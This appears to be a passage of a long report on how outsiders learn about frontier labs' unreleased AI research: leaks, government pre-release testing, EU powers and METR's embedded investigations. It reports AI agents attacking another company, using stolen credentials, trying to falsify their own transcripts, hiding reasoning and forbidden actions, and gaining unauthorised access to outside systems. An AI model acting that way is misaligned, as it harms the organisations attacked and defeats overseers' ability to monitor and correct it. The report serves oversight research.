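Mills showed readers no internal documents or test results, but she pointed to public evidence that powerful unreleased models existed, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an Anthropic mathematician had presented using a research version of Claude. The proof is strong evidence of the model's capability, but it doesn't show whether anyone can control the model.

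Neither company's reply, as Mills reported it, disputed the central claim. OpenAI's spokesperson said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more work on security, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". That is a fair objection to keeping dangerous models inside the labs, and it also gives outsiders a reason to want information about models they will never be able to use.

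Readers could not tell how many employees "many" meant, which company's models had hidden their reasoning, how often they had done so, or whether it had happened during ordinary work or only in tests designed to provoke it. Two dozen worried people can show that a debate is taking place, but they may not be typical of their colleagues, since those who are content with their company's safety work have less reason to call a reporter.

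Some support for the claim about reasoning had come from people willing to use their names. In an October letter, written after OpenAI fired them, Korbak and colleagues said that Tomek Korbak had worked on finding out why "monitorability" had dropped in the company's Astra-class models. Monitorability is how well people can detect a model's misbehaviour by reading its reasoning. They also quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying publicly that monitorability was fragile and getting worse. Their claim of a decline is more modest than a claim of deliberate deception, but it concerns a specific family of models and a property that researchers can study.

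Other outlets soon made the November story sound more certain than it was. Two days later, Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to* (2026) attributed it to more than two dozen employees, although Mills had written "sources" and had also spoken to people outside the companies. The headline claimed that the latest models would soon be able to "trick us", but the researcher behind that claim was talking about what would happen if labs kept making models much smarter.

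The November story closely resembles the hypothetical case of a training method that makes a model hide its mistakes. A rival lab that read the story would learn that advanced models can conceal their reasoning, and might check its own systems for the problem. But it would not learn which training method to avoid or how to detect the concealment.

### Resignations and open letters

Employees who speak publicly under their own names are easier to question than anonymous sources, but they often reveal less about research. For example, Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned on 9 February 2026 and posted a long letter on X. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk*, he wrote that "the world is in peril" from a series of interconnected crises, of which AI was only one. South First's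 opinion piece *A coincidence that felt consequential* (2026) called the letter a moral resignation rather than a whistleblower document, because Sharma did not accuse the company of anything.

Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same day for a more specific reason, but it concerned a public product. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026), she objected to advertisements in ChatGPT and feared that the company was losing interest in the larger problems AI poses for society. Neither of the two departures revealed an unpublished experiment, although news coverage grouped them together as a safety shake-up.

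Novara Media quoted Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, as warning that the people building AI sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before 2030. This is testimony about what his colleagues believed, which might reflect results they had seen inside the lab or arguments that anyone can read. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, came closer to describing a technical problem that month. Wright (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*, quotes his warning that models were becoming so aware of their situation that researchers were losing the ability to evaluate them when the models believed nobody was watching.

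The largest public statement of the year was *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter published on 28 July. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to slow the automation of AI research. An early version of the page listed 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 on 2 August. Korbak and colleagues put the number from OpenAI at 394.

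The letter is good evidence that concern about the pace of AI had spread well beyond a few dissidents. It is weaker evidence of what staff think independently of their employers, because the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it, so an employee took much less risk by signing than by leaking a test result.

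The signatories wrote only that leading companies believed they could be close to automating research. Some added personal comments. Matthew Rahtz, who had evaluated AI capabilities for three years and worked at Google, called the recent pace of progress "a shock". His job makes that worth taking seriously, but he did not say which results had surprised him. Outsiders would have learned more about automation from a single figure for how much of a lab's research AI now does than from many more signatures.

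Public statements and leaks can spread widely within hours, but only after someone decides to speak. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reported in November that some OpenAI staff had raised concerns internally about the company's security practices before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022. The earliest warnings were about four years old when the article appeared.

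### How labs respond to leaks

A lab that fears leaks can compartmentalise, giving employees only the information they need for their own jobs. This reduces the number of people who could talk to a reporter, but also the number of colleagues elsewhere in the company who might notice a safety problem.

OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers in the autumn is the clearest evidence that staff can lose their jobs over how they handle sensitive information. On 1 September, The Information had published an article on concerns about monitoring Astra. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that the researchers denied being its source. They said the article had damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits for models that are hard to monitor.

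Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, said the company told him verbally that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. Jasmine Wang said she was told her firing concerned access to an executive's email, which she had received for recruiting and had asked IT to remove. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not give details or link the dismissals to METR. The company also denied firing them for raising safety concerns, according to a CNBC report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

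Weeks before the firings, OpenAI had seemed fairly tolerant of public criticism. On 11 September Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) collected this post and similar ones by the other two employees. Colleagues who don't know the real reason for the firings may decide it is safer to stay silent, though the timing does not prove that OpenAI punished the three for their opinions.

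None of this shows that OpenAI restricted what its remaining staff could see. Korbak and colleagues described fear and unclear rules, and worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify giving outside auditors less access, but they did not report that it had done so. New limits on internal access would also be hard to attribute to leaks, because a lab would introduce many of the same limits to protect its research from spies.

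The dismissals did not stop people from talking. Less than eight weeks after they became public, Mills had more than two dozen sources for her story about unreleased models. She did not say how many of them still worked at the labs.

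## Government access to models before release

Government testers can run a model themselves, while readers of a leaked story have to rely on someone else's description of it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, is mainly responsible for this testing in the United States, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) does it in Britain. Neither can force a lab to grant pre-deployment access, meaning permission to test a model before its public release.

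### How a test works

A test starts with an agreement between the institute and the lab. CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced its first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that these gave the government access to each company's major new models before and after release, but did not provide for public reports on the tests. In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

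The public can rarely read such contracts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that labs usually negotiate access to non-public material case by case, and can substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what gets published.

Next, the lab supplies a version of the model. Labs save many versions, called checkpoints, as they train a model, and later ones are often more capable. A test of an early checkpoint can therefore make the final model look less dangerous than it is.

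Testers usually have little time. METR, which is not a government body, had three weeks with GPT-5. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) suggested that labs might let CAISI test a model two or three weeks before general release. That is enough time to run a large set of existing tests, but not to design many new ones if a result is surprising.

What testers can learn also depends on the kind of access they have. With query access only, they can send prompts and read the answers, as a customer would. If they can also read the model's reasoning, they have a better chance of noticing that it has recognised a test or is planning something it doesn't mention in its answer. A version with reduced safeguards shows what the model could do for someone who got past its refusals. Without one, testers may mistake a refusal for an inability. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National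 Security Testing*, the May announcement from CAISI's parent agency, NIST, says that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. It does not mention access to reasoning or to training records.

CAISI focuses on capabilities that matter for national security, and the agreements let it test in classified environments. Staff from other agencies can take part and give feedback through a group of government specialists called the TRAINS Taskforce. The lab then learns the findings and decides what to do. NIST described the resulting product improvements as voluntary.

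What the public learns depends on the institute. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. In June, the administration reportedly told it to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). For much of CAISI's work on unreleased models, outsiders know only the total number of evaluations, not which models it tested.

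### What AISI found in Mythos Preview

AISI still publishes detailed results. Its best-known test of 2026 covered Anthropic's Mythos Preview. AISI had early access to the model, according to *That Mythos moment* by the law firm Stephenson Harwood. After Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, AISI published its results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

The first part of the evaluation used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. For the harder challenges, AISI averaged the results of five runs per model, with up to 50 million tokens (the chunks of text a model processes) in each run. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of those tasks before April 2025.

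These challenges test separate skills, so AISI also built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. It was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three attempts, and it averaged 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

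Mythos Preview did not complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on the technology that controls physical equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems.

The simulated networks had no active defenders, and Mythos Preview faced no penalty for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against good defences. The testers had also told the model to attack, so the results don't show how likely it is to attack on its own initiative.

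Ten attempts is a small sample, so three successes are compatible with a true success rate between about 7% and 65%. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint of the same model, which completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. The improvement from three to six could be luck, but the older checkpoint could not complete "Cooling Tower". AISI took this as a warning that a model's capabilities can change between checkpoints without a new release. A government that tests only one checkpoint may miss such changes.

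For outsiders, the evaluation improved on the model's system card because people who did not work for Anthropic had run the tests. Ball and Frazier treated it as confirmation of the company's claims. However, the evaluation covered only cyberattacks, and AISI did not state how long it had the model, whether it could read the model's reasoning, or whether Anthropic had reduced the safeguards. The public learned from Anthropic, not AISI, that earlier versions had tried to conceal forbidden actions during internal use.

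### From compulsory reports to voluntary access

For a little over a year, US labs had a legal duty to tell the government about some of their unreleased models. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required developers of the most powerful models to report on their training plans, security and safety test results. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence.

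The threshold was 10²⁶ computing operations, so a large training run could trigger the duty even if the lab never intended to release the model. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and no later federal arrangement has had an equivalent trigger. The 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI survived because they were voluntary.

A president probably could not bring back a stronger version alone. Ball and Frazier argue that the Defense Production Act lets the government gather information about industry, but that none of its powers clearly covers forcing a company to hand over a model. They find two other possible laws even less suitable. A legally secure compulsory system would probably need an act of Congress.

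Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026 revived the question of government access before release. One senior White House adviser suggested a licensing system like the one for new medicines. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how opposition from technology executives helped delay a planned order in May. A leaked draft would have given the government 90 days with a model, but the version Trump signed on 2 June cut this to 30.

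Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

The order also directed agencies to design a voluntary framework with the labs. A lab can ask whether a model under development is covered and, if so, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the government and the lab choose together. The period therefore ends when the first partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does.

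In June, CSIS saw the order largely as an extension of existing practice to more agencies, noting that five major developers already had testing agreements with CAISI. The order is narrower than that practice in one respect, because a model qualifies only through its cyber capabilities. The Congressional Research Service identified three possible gaps in the voluntary approach: a major developer might refuse to take part, the criteria might exclude important models, or the review might be too short to find the risks.

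### Licensing in practice?

Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration used a different legal power. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick directed Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every foreign national, including those employed by Anthropic. The company had launched Fable 5 three days earlier. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from a British security think tank, explains that the directive was an export control, and that officials and Anthropic disagreed about a jailbreak, a method of getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic cut off all its customers to avoid the difficulties of applying the directive to only some users. The shutdown lasted 19 days, according to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026).

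On 26 June, while those models were still offline, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. The company said it had done so at the government's request and had told officials who the partners were. Altman called this "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps together amount to licensing because the government decides what standards a model must meet, who receives it early and when the public can have it. In his view, OpenAI agreed to a voluntary request after seeing what happened to its rival, and every other lab will have learned the same lesson.

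However, Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The administration can also point out that it acted against Anthropic under export-control law, not the order, and that the models were already public. Its actions therefore did not strictly contradict the text.

The legal basis for those controls is in doubt. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls export-control law a strained fit for them, and notes that in May 2025 the administration rescinded the rule that would have put model weights on the control list. Law professor Alan Rozenshtein described the directive as a "standardless export letter". A lab might well win a lawsuit, but a long case could hurt it more than a short delay would, especially if it also wants government contracts.

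"Licensing in practice" is therefore a fair description of what happened in June and July. The phrase is harder to apply to the months since, because the public does not know which models the government has reviewed, how long the reviews took or whether the government asked for changes. Some people in the industry would accept a formal power to block models. Rozenshtein quotes Amodei as arguing that government should have this power if third-party assessments find unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism.

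Formal licensing would also guarantee that officials could examine every model that needed a licence. Under the current arrangement, they can pressure a lab that wants to sell a model, but they have much less leverage over a lab that plans to keep its model internal.

### A framework the public cannot read

The White House finished the framework by its August deadline but decided not to publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Only participating companies would receive the details (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that those at a White House meeting accepted this arrangement, while much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered.

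Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from unnamed sources. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), people who had heard about the meetings said the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. During the review, the models must stay in high-security environments with limited access and detailed logs of who uses them.

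Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. In September the government released 132 pages, but the AI critic Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed very little. At the end of October, the White House's cyber office refused to hand over key documents despite an agreement with the non-profit the previous month, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The office withheld all 30 records at issue and cited national security among its reasons, Reed (2026) reported in *White House withholds AI testing framework records*.

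The government has reasonable grounds for keeping some of this secret. A lab that knew the exact tests could train a model to do badly on them, and a foreign government could learn which weaknesses worried American officials most. De Mooy accepts that some technical details should be classified, but points out that the US has handled similar problems differently. For decades, export rules have included public thresholds, such as encryption key length or computer performance, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. Companies knew whether the rules applied to them, and outsiders could debate where the thresholds should be.

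De Mooy proposes that the government at least publish annual figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. The figures would not reveal any test questions and would help settle the argument about licensing.

### What the EU can demand

European officials have a published legal basis for demanding access. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce two powers that RUSI contrasts with the American approach. Article 91 of the AI Act allows the office to require information and documents from a provider. Article 92 allows it to evaluate a model, bring in independent experts to do so, and request access to the model, including its source code.

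The Commission can fine a provider that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict a model's access to the EU market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In September a Commission spokesman said it could also recall a model "in extreme cases and where necessary" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

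The AI Office has used the first of these powers, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said the office had asked about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. These followed the Hugging Face incident and a separate case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the EU AI Office had first reviewed documents that the companies provided voluntarily and judged them insufficient. The case shows what a legal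 power adds, since a lab would have been free to refuse if CAISI or AISI had asked for more.

As of early December, there was no public sign that the AI Office had used its power to evaluate a model. It may not have the staff to do so often. Its evaluation unit had 36 people shortly before the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act applies to the summer's incidents. It regulates models on the EU market, and a lab could argue that an internal prototype in California is not on any market.

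The threat of fines can also make labs more guarded. RUSI observes that labs are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. AISI does not have this problem, but it has to accept whatever terms a lab will agree to. A lab might show AISI a worrying result to get help with it, but show the AI Office the same result only when it has to.

### Models that no one plans to release

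All of these arrangements work best when a lab is preparing a release. The American order counts the government's 30 days back from a planned release to partners. According to Axios, officials encouraged companies in August to share models as close to public release as possible, not early-stage ones. That makes sense if the aim is to protect hospitals and banks from a new product, because an early checkpoint could give a wrong impression of it. But it leaves out models that a lab does not intend to release, such as OpenAI's research prototype in the July incident.

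Through voluntary access, CAISI has tested models that remained unreleased, and the order lets a lab ask for a decision on a model under development. But NIST did not say whether the labs had planned to release the models that CAISI tested. A government may therefore see an internal model if a lab offers it, but a lab can avoid sharing one by not mentioning it.

Even when a release is planned, internal use can begin long before the government gets access. A full 30-day review of Mythos Preview would have started on 8 March, 12 days after Anthropic's staff began using it widely. A similar review of GPT-4 would have started about five months after OpenAI began using it internally.

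The second limit is that testers examine a model, while much unpublished research concerns how labs make models. Testers can measure how well a model writes malicious code without learning which training method produced the skill. They also cannot see failed experiments or models that the lab abandoned for behaving badly.

Brundage and colleagues argue that even rigorous tests of individual models are not enough to check a company's safety claims, because risks also depend on its hardware, security and management. They want auditors to have access to a lab's staff, training processes, internal decisions and records of how it uses its computing power. Such an audit is more like the work of outside staff based in a lab, or of assessors who read confidential evidence, than a government test before release.

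De Mooy adds that reviewing models one at a time misses risks from groups of AI agents that share information and use each other's work. A model that seems safe on its own may behave differently as one of hundreds of agents on a company's internal systems, which is how labs increasingly use their models.

Officials may sometimes learn more than the tests show. The Congressional Research Service expects that labs in the voluntary framework could face more probing questions about a model's design, training data and red-teaming results. What officials learn will depend on which questions they think to ask and how much the lab chooses to answer.

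The government would probably not notice the hypothetical training method that makes a model hide its mistakes. The lab does not plan to release the model, so there is no upcoming release to prompt a review. If the lab later used the method in a commercial model, CAISI could test that model, but a benchmark of cyber capabilities would not be designed to find concealed mistakes. A tester who could read the model's reasoning might notice something odd, unless the model hid its reasoning too. Even then, the tester would need the lab's records to trace the behaviour to the training method.

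### Who learns the results

A government that finds a serious problem still has to decide whom to tell. The lab will usually hear first, because only the lab can fix the model. CAISI can share its findings with specialists in other agencies, but fewer of them can see the results if they are classified. The order lets agencies share their assessments of cyber capabilities with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", so they could in principle warn a rival lab. Nobody outside the process knows whether they have done so.

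For cyber risks, Ball and Frazier suggest that CAISI tell the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency what a new model can do. That agency would help local governments, companies and others strengthen their defences before the release, and they would not need to see the confidential test results. This would work less well for a flaw in how labs train models, because the people who most need the warning are researchers at competing companies. Officials could describe the behaviour without revealing the method, but there are so few frontier labs that a competitor might guess where the problem came from.

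There are good reasons to limit who sees the full results. The Congressional Research Service warns that a large collection of sensitive details about models and cyber threats would attract hackers. But AISI published the success rates, the size of the tests and the main weaknesses of its simulations without giving instructions for an attack. In the same report, it advised organisations to install security updates and control access to their systems. Other labs could also compare their own models with the published results.

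It is unclear whether AISI will keep getting early access to American models. The White House has not disclosed whether any foreign government can qualify as a trusted partner. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the framework prevents labs from sharing models with foreign governments at all. If it does, the labs might have to withhold their most capable models from AISI until after release. CAISI could still test them, but it has reportedly stopped publishing its findings.

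## Outside staff working inside a lab

Government testers usually work from their own offices, on whatever version of a model the lab sends them. An outsider working inside the lab can also ask who selected a set of records, and can request more if the set looks too small. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic let outside staff work this way, most of them from METR.

### Inspectors, evaluators and secondees

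Outsiders can work inside a company under three arrangements. A resident inspector works at the company for a regulator and has legal power to inspect it. An embedded evaluator works for an outside body that the company has invited in, usually for a limited task. A secondee is an employee whom one organisation temporarily lends to another, normally to do the host's everyday work.

No frontier lab has publicly reported hosting a resident inspector from any government. The EU's AI Office can demand access to a model, but the AI Act does not provide for stationing officials at labs. Embedded evaluators examine some of what a resident inspector would, but they are there because the lab agreed to it.

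Examples of people moving from labs into government are fairly easy to find, though few are secondments in the strict sense. In June 2025 the US Army swore in four technology executives as part-time reserve officers to advise it, including OpenAI's chief product officer, Kevin Weil, and Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth. They kept their company jobs. AISI has recruited former lab researchers such as Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming its chief scientist. Such recruits know how a lab works, but their knowledge goes out of date, and they may still owe their former employer confidentiality.

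Secondments of government officials to frontier labs are poorly documented. Neither the lab nor the government has to announce one, so it is hard to tell whether they are rare or just not made public. The Pentagon has sent military officers to spend about a year at large companies since the 1990s, but those officers go to learn how businesses operate. An official seconded to a frontier lab would find it hard to share information about unpublished research. They would take instructions from a manager at the lab, probably under a confidentiality agreement, and their own agency would want the lab to accept the next person it sent.

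### Six days at OpenAI

The best-documented placement followed the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on another company. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR investigated with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, who joined them as a METR contractor. They published their findings on 26 August 2026 in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

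The team reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and planned to spend two days on its premises, starting that evening. Their first report raised questions about how OpenAI had assembled the records, so the company invited them back on 5 and 6 August. Their second report noted that the records were incomplete. OpenAI then produced a larger set, and the team returned on 15 and 16 August to read it.

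OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything the team read dated from 7 July or later. According to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and continued to compromise the company's own infrastructure after 13 July, but the investigation did not cover either.

The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment and any collaboration between agents. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. METR had argued in July that an investigation like this should also ask whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The agreement left out these three questions,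 along with OpenAI's safeguards and its plans to fix the problem.

Within those limits, the team had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and full written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. It also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. It could not search OpenAI's systems directly, but it could ask for more data, and OpenAI provided more datasets several times.

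The team could not query the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. The team could read what the agents had done, but without the model it could not rerun an episode with one detail changed to find out why.

Three investigators could not read 1,300 transcripts in six days, because many were millions of tokens long. They delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's public models, using about $400,000 of free credits from the company. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only spot-check. One agent missed a large amount of data while making a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The model also tended to adopt the point of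 view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, its write-up did not make clear that an agent's use of stolen credentials was malicious.

The choice of GPT-5.6 Sol was also a problem because about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The investigators did not catch it lying in its analysis, but admitted they might not have noticed if it had.

METR took no payment apart from the credits. OpenAI agreed at the start that the team could describe the broad scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the team paraphrased others and marked where it had done so. OpenAI also removed some context on how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators said that, apart from the redactions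 they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

### How much the investigators could establish

Critics thought the team was too small and the scope far too narrow, since agents had also misbehaved before and after the chosen dates. They also objected to calling the report independent when OpenAI could remove non-public material and decide whether to invite outsiders again. Some wanted a body more like the US National Transportation Safety Board, which can investigate an air crash without the airline's consent.

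The investigators had themselves disclosed most of the facts behind these complaints. They also admitted that they had worried a harsh report might discourage other labs from inviting outsiders in, and that this worry affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They said they still stood by their substantive claims.

The team could partly test whether OpenAI had shown them a flattering selection of records. They picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board, and that the dataset contained a little over 90% of that activity. This is good evidence against large gaps. The check would not have revealed whether OpenAI had altered the messages and the transcripts together, but the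 team saw no sign of that.

If the work had ended after two days as planned, the public would have had a thinner and partly mistaken account. The team had thought a word that appeared throughout the messages was the name of a project phase, and learned only on its third visit that it was the name of an agent. On the second-to-last day, the team discovered how far the agents had gone in trying to falsify their own transcripts. This supports the critics' point about time, although it also counts in OpenAI's favour that the company kept inviting the team back.

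More days would not have fixed the report's limited scope. It describes at length how the agents behaved during one week, but it contains almost no independent information about how OpenAI trained the model, which is the unpublished research another lab would most need to know about.

Lack of access to the model also seriously handicapped the team at OpenAI, as Anthropic's review of several of its own incidents showed. In July Anthropic said its models had attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. Its staff later reran the models from points in the original transcripts with edited evidence. Clearer evidence that the systems were real did not meaningfully change one model's behaviour until that evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. The team at OpenAI had to rely on similar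 statements and could not test them this way.

### Longer stays at Anthropic

METR had already tried a different kind of placement in the spring, when one of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic testing some of the systems that monitor the company's internal agents. Anthropic received a 26-page report, but only some METR staff received a copy, which was redacted (METR, 2026). METR published more detail in May. One employee from METR and one from Redwood also spent three weeks on a similar exercise at OpenAI, which led to a public report on 22 October, according to METR's *Updates*. Both exercises found weaknesses that the labs hadn't known about.

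Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a longer placement, in which METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time employees inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They studied how much AI is speeding up the lab's own research, which is one of the hardest questions for outsiders to answer. They held about 15 interviews and went through internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

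METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have been surprising. METR guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic had attributed the speed-up before Mythos Preview to human research and could not publish the details. This is compatible with METR's view that factors other than AI had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

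METR's staff could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August, the company's public risk report described the effect of AI on its research as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less certain, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). It gave a central estimate of just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was not false, but no one outside could have known how close the estimate was to two.

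The difference mattered because Anthropic has an early warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. METR published a table describing the evidence it had seen but could not discuss, including estimates of algorithmic progress. This is better than removing the evidence silently, because readers learn which parts of the argument they cannot check.

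Anthropic also cancelled METR's check of how the company divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. It did so midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR disclosed the cancellation, and also that one member of its team had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

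### New terms and an unfinished inquiry

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September that every frontier lab give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive this access. The company was also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It said evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

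EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that six METR employees took part, with company equipment and workspace. A Ukrainian article by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, quotes more of the terms. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

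These terms are much better for outsiders than earlier ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) came out five days after the October announcement. Under the agreement for that review, Anthropic could have blocked publication entirely, though it removed nothing. The November assessment of research speed was also done under broader terms, which let Anthropic redact any non-public information. Neither publication shows how the narrower categories will work in practice.

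A separate METR inquiry at Anthropic, announced in September, covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. Anthropic's agreement gives METR transcripts from beyond the incident dates and lets employees share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks, but the parties can extend it, and Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary. As written, these terms avoid the two worst restrictions at OpenAI, the short visits and the fixed 18-day window.

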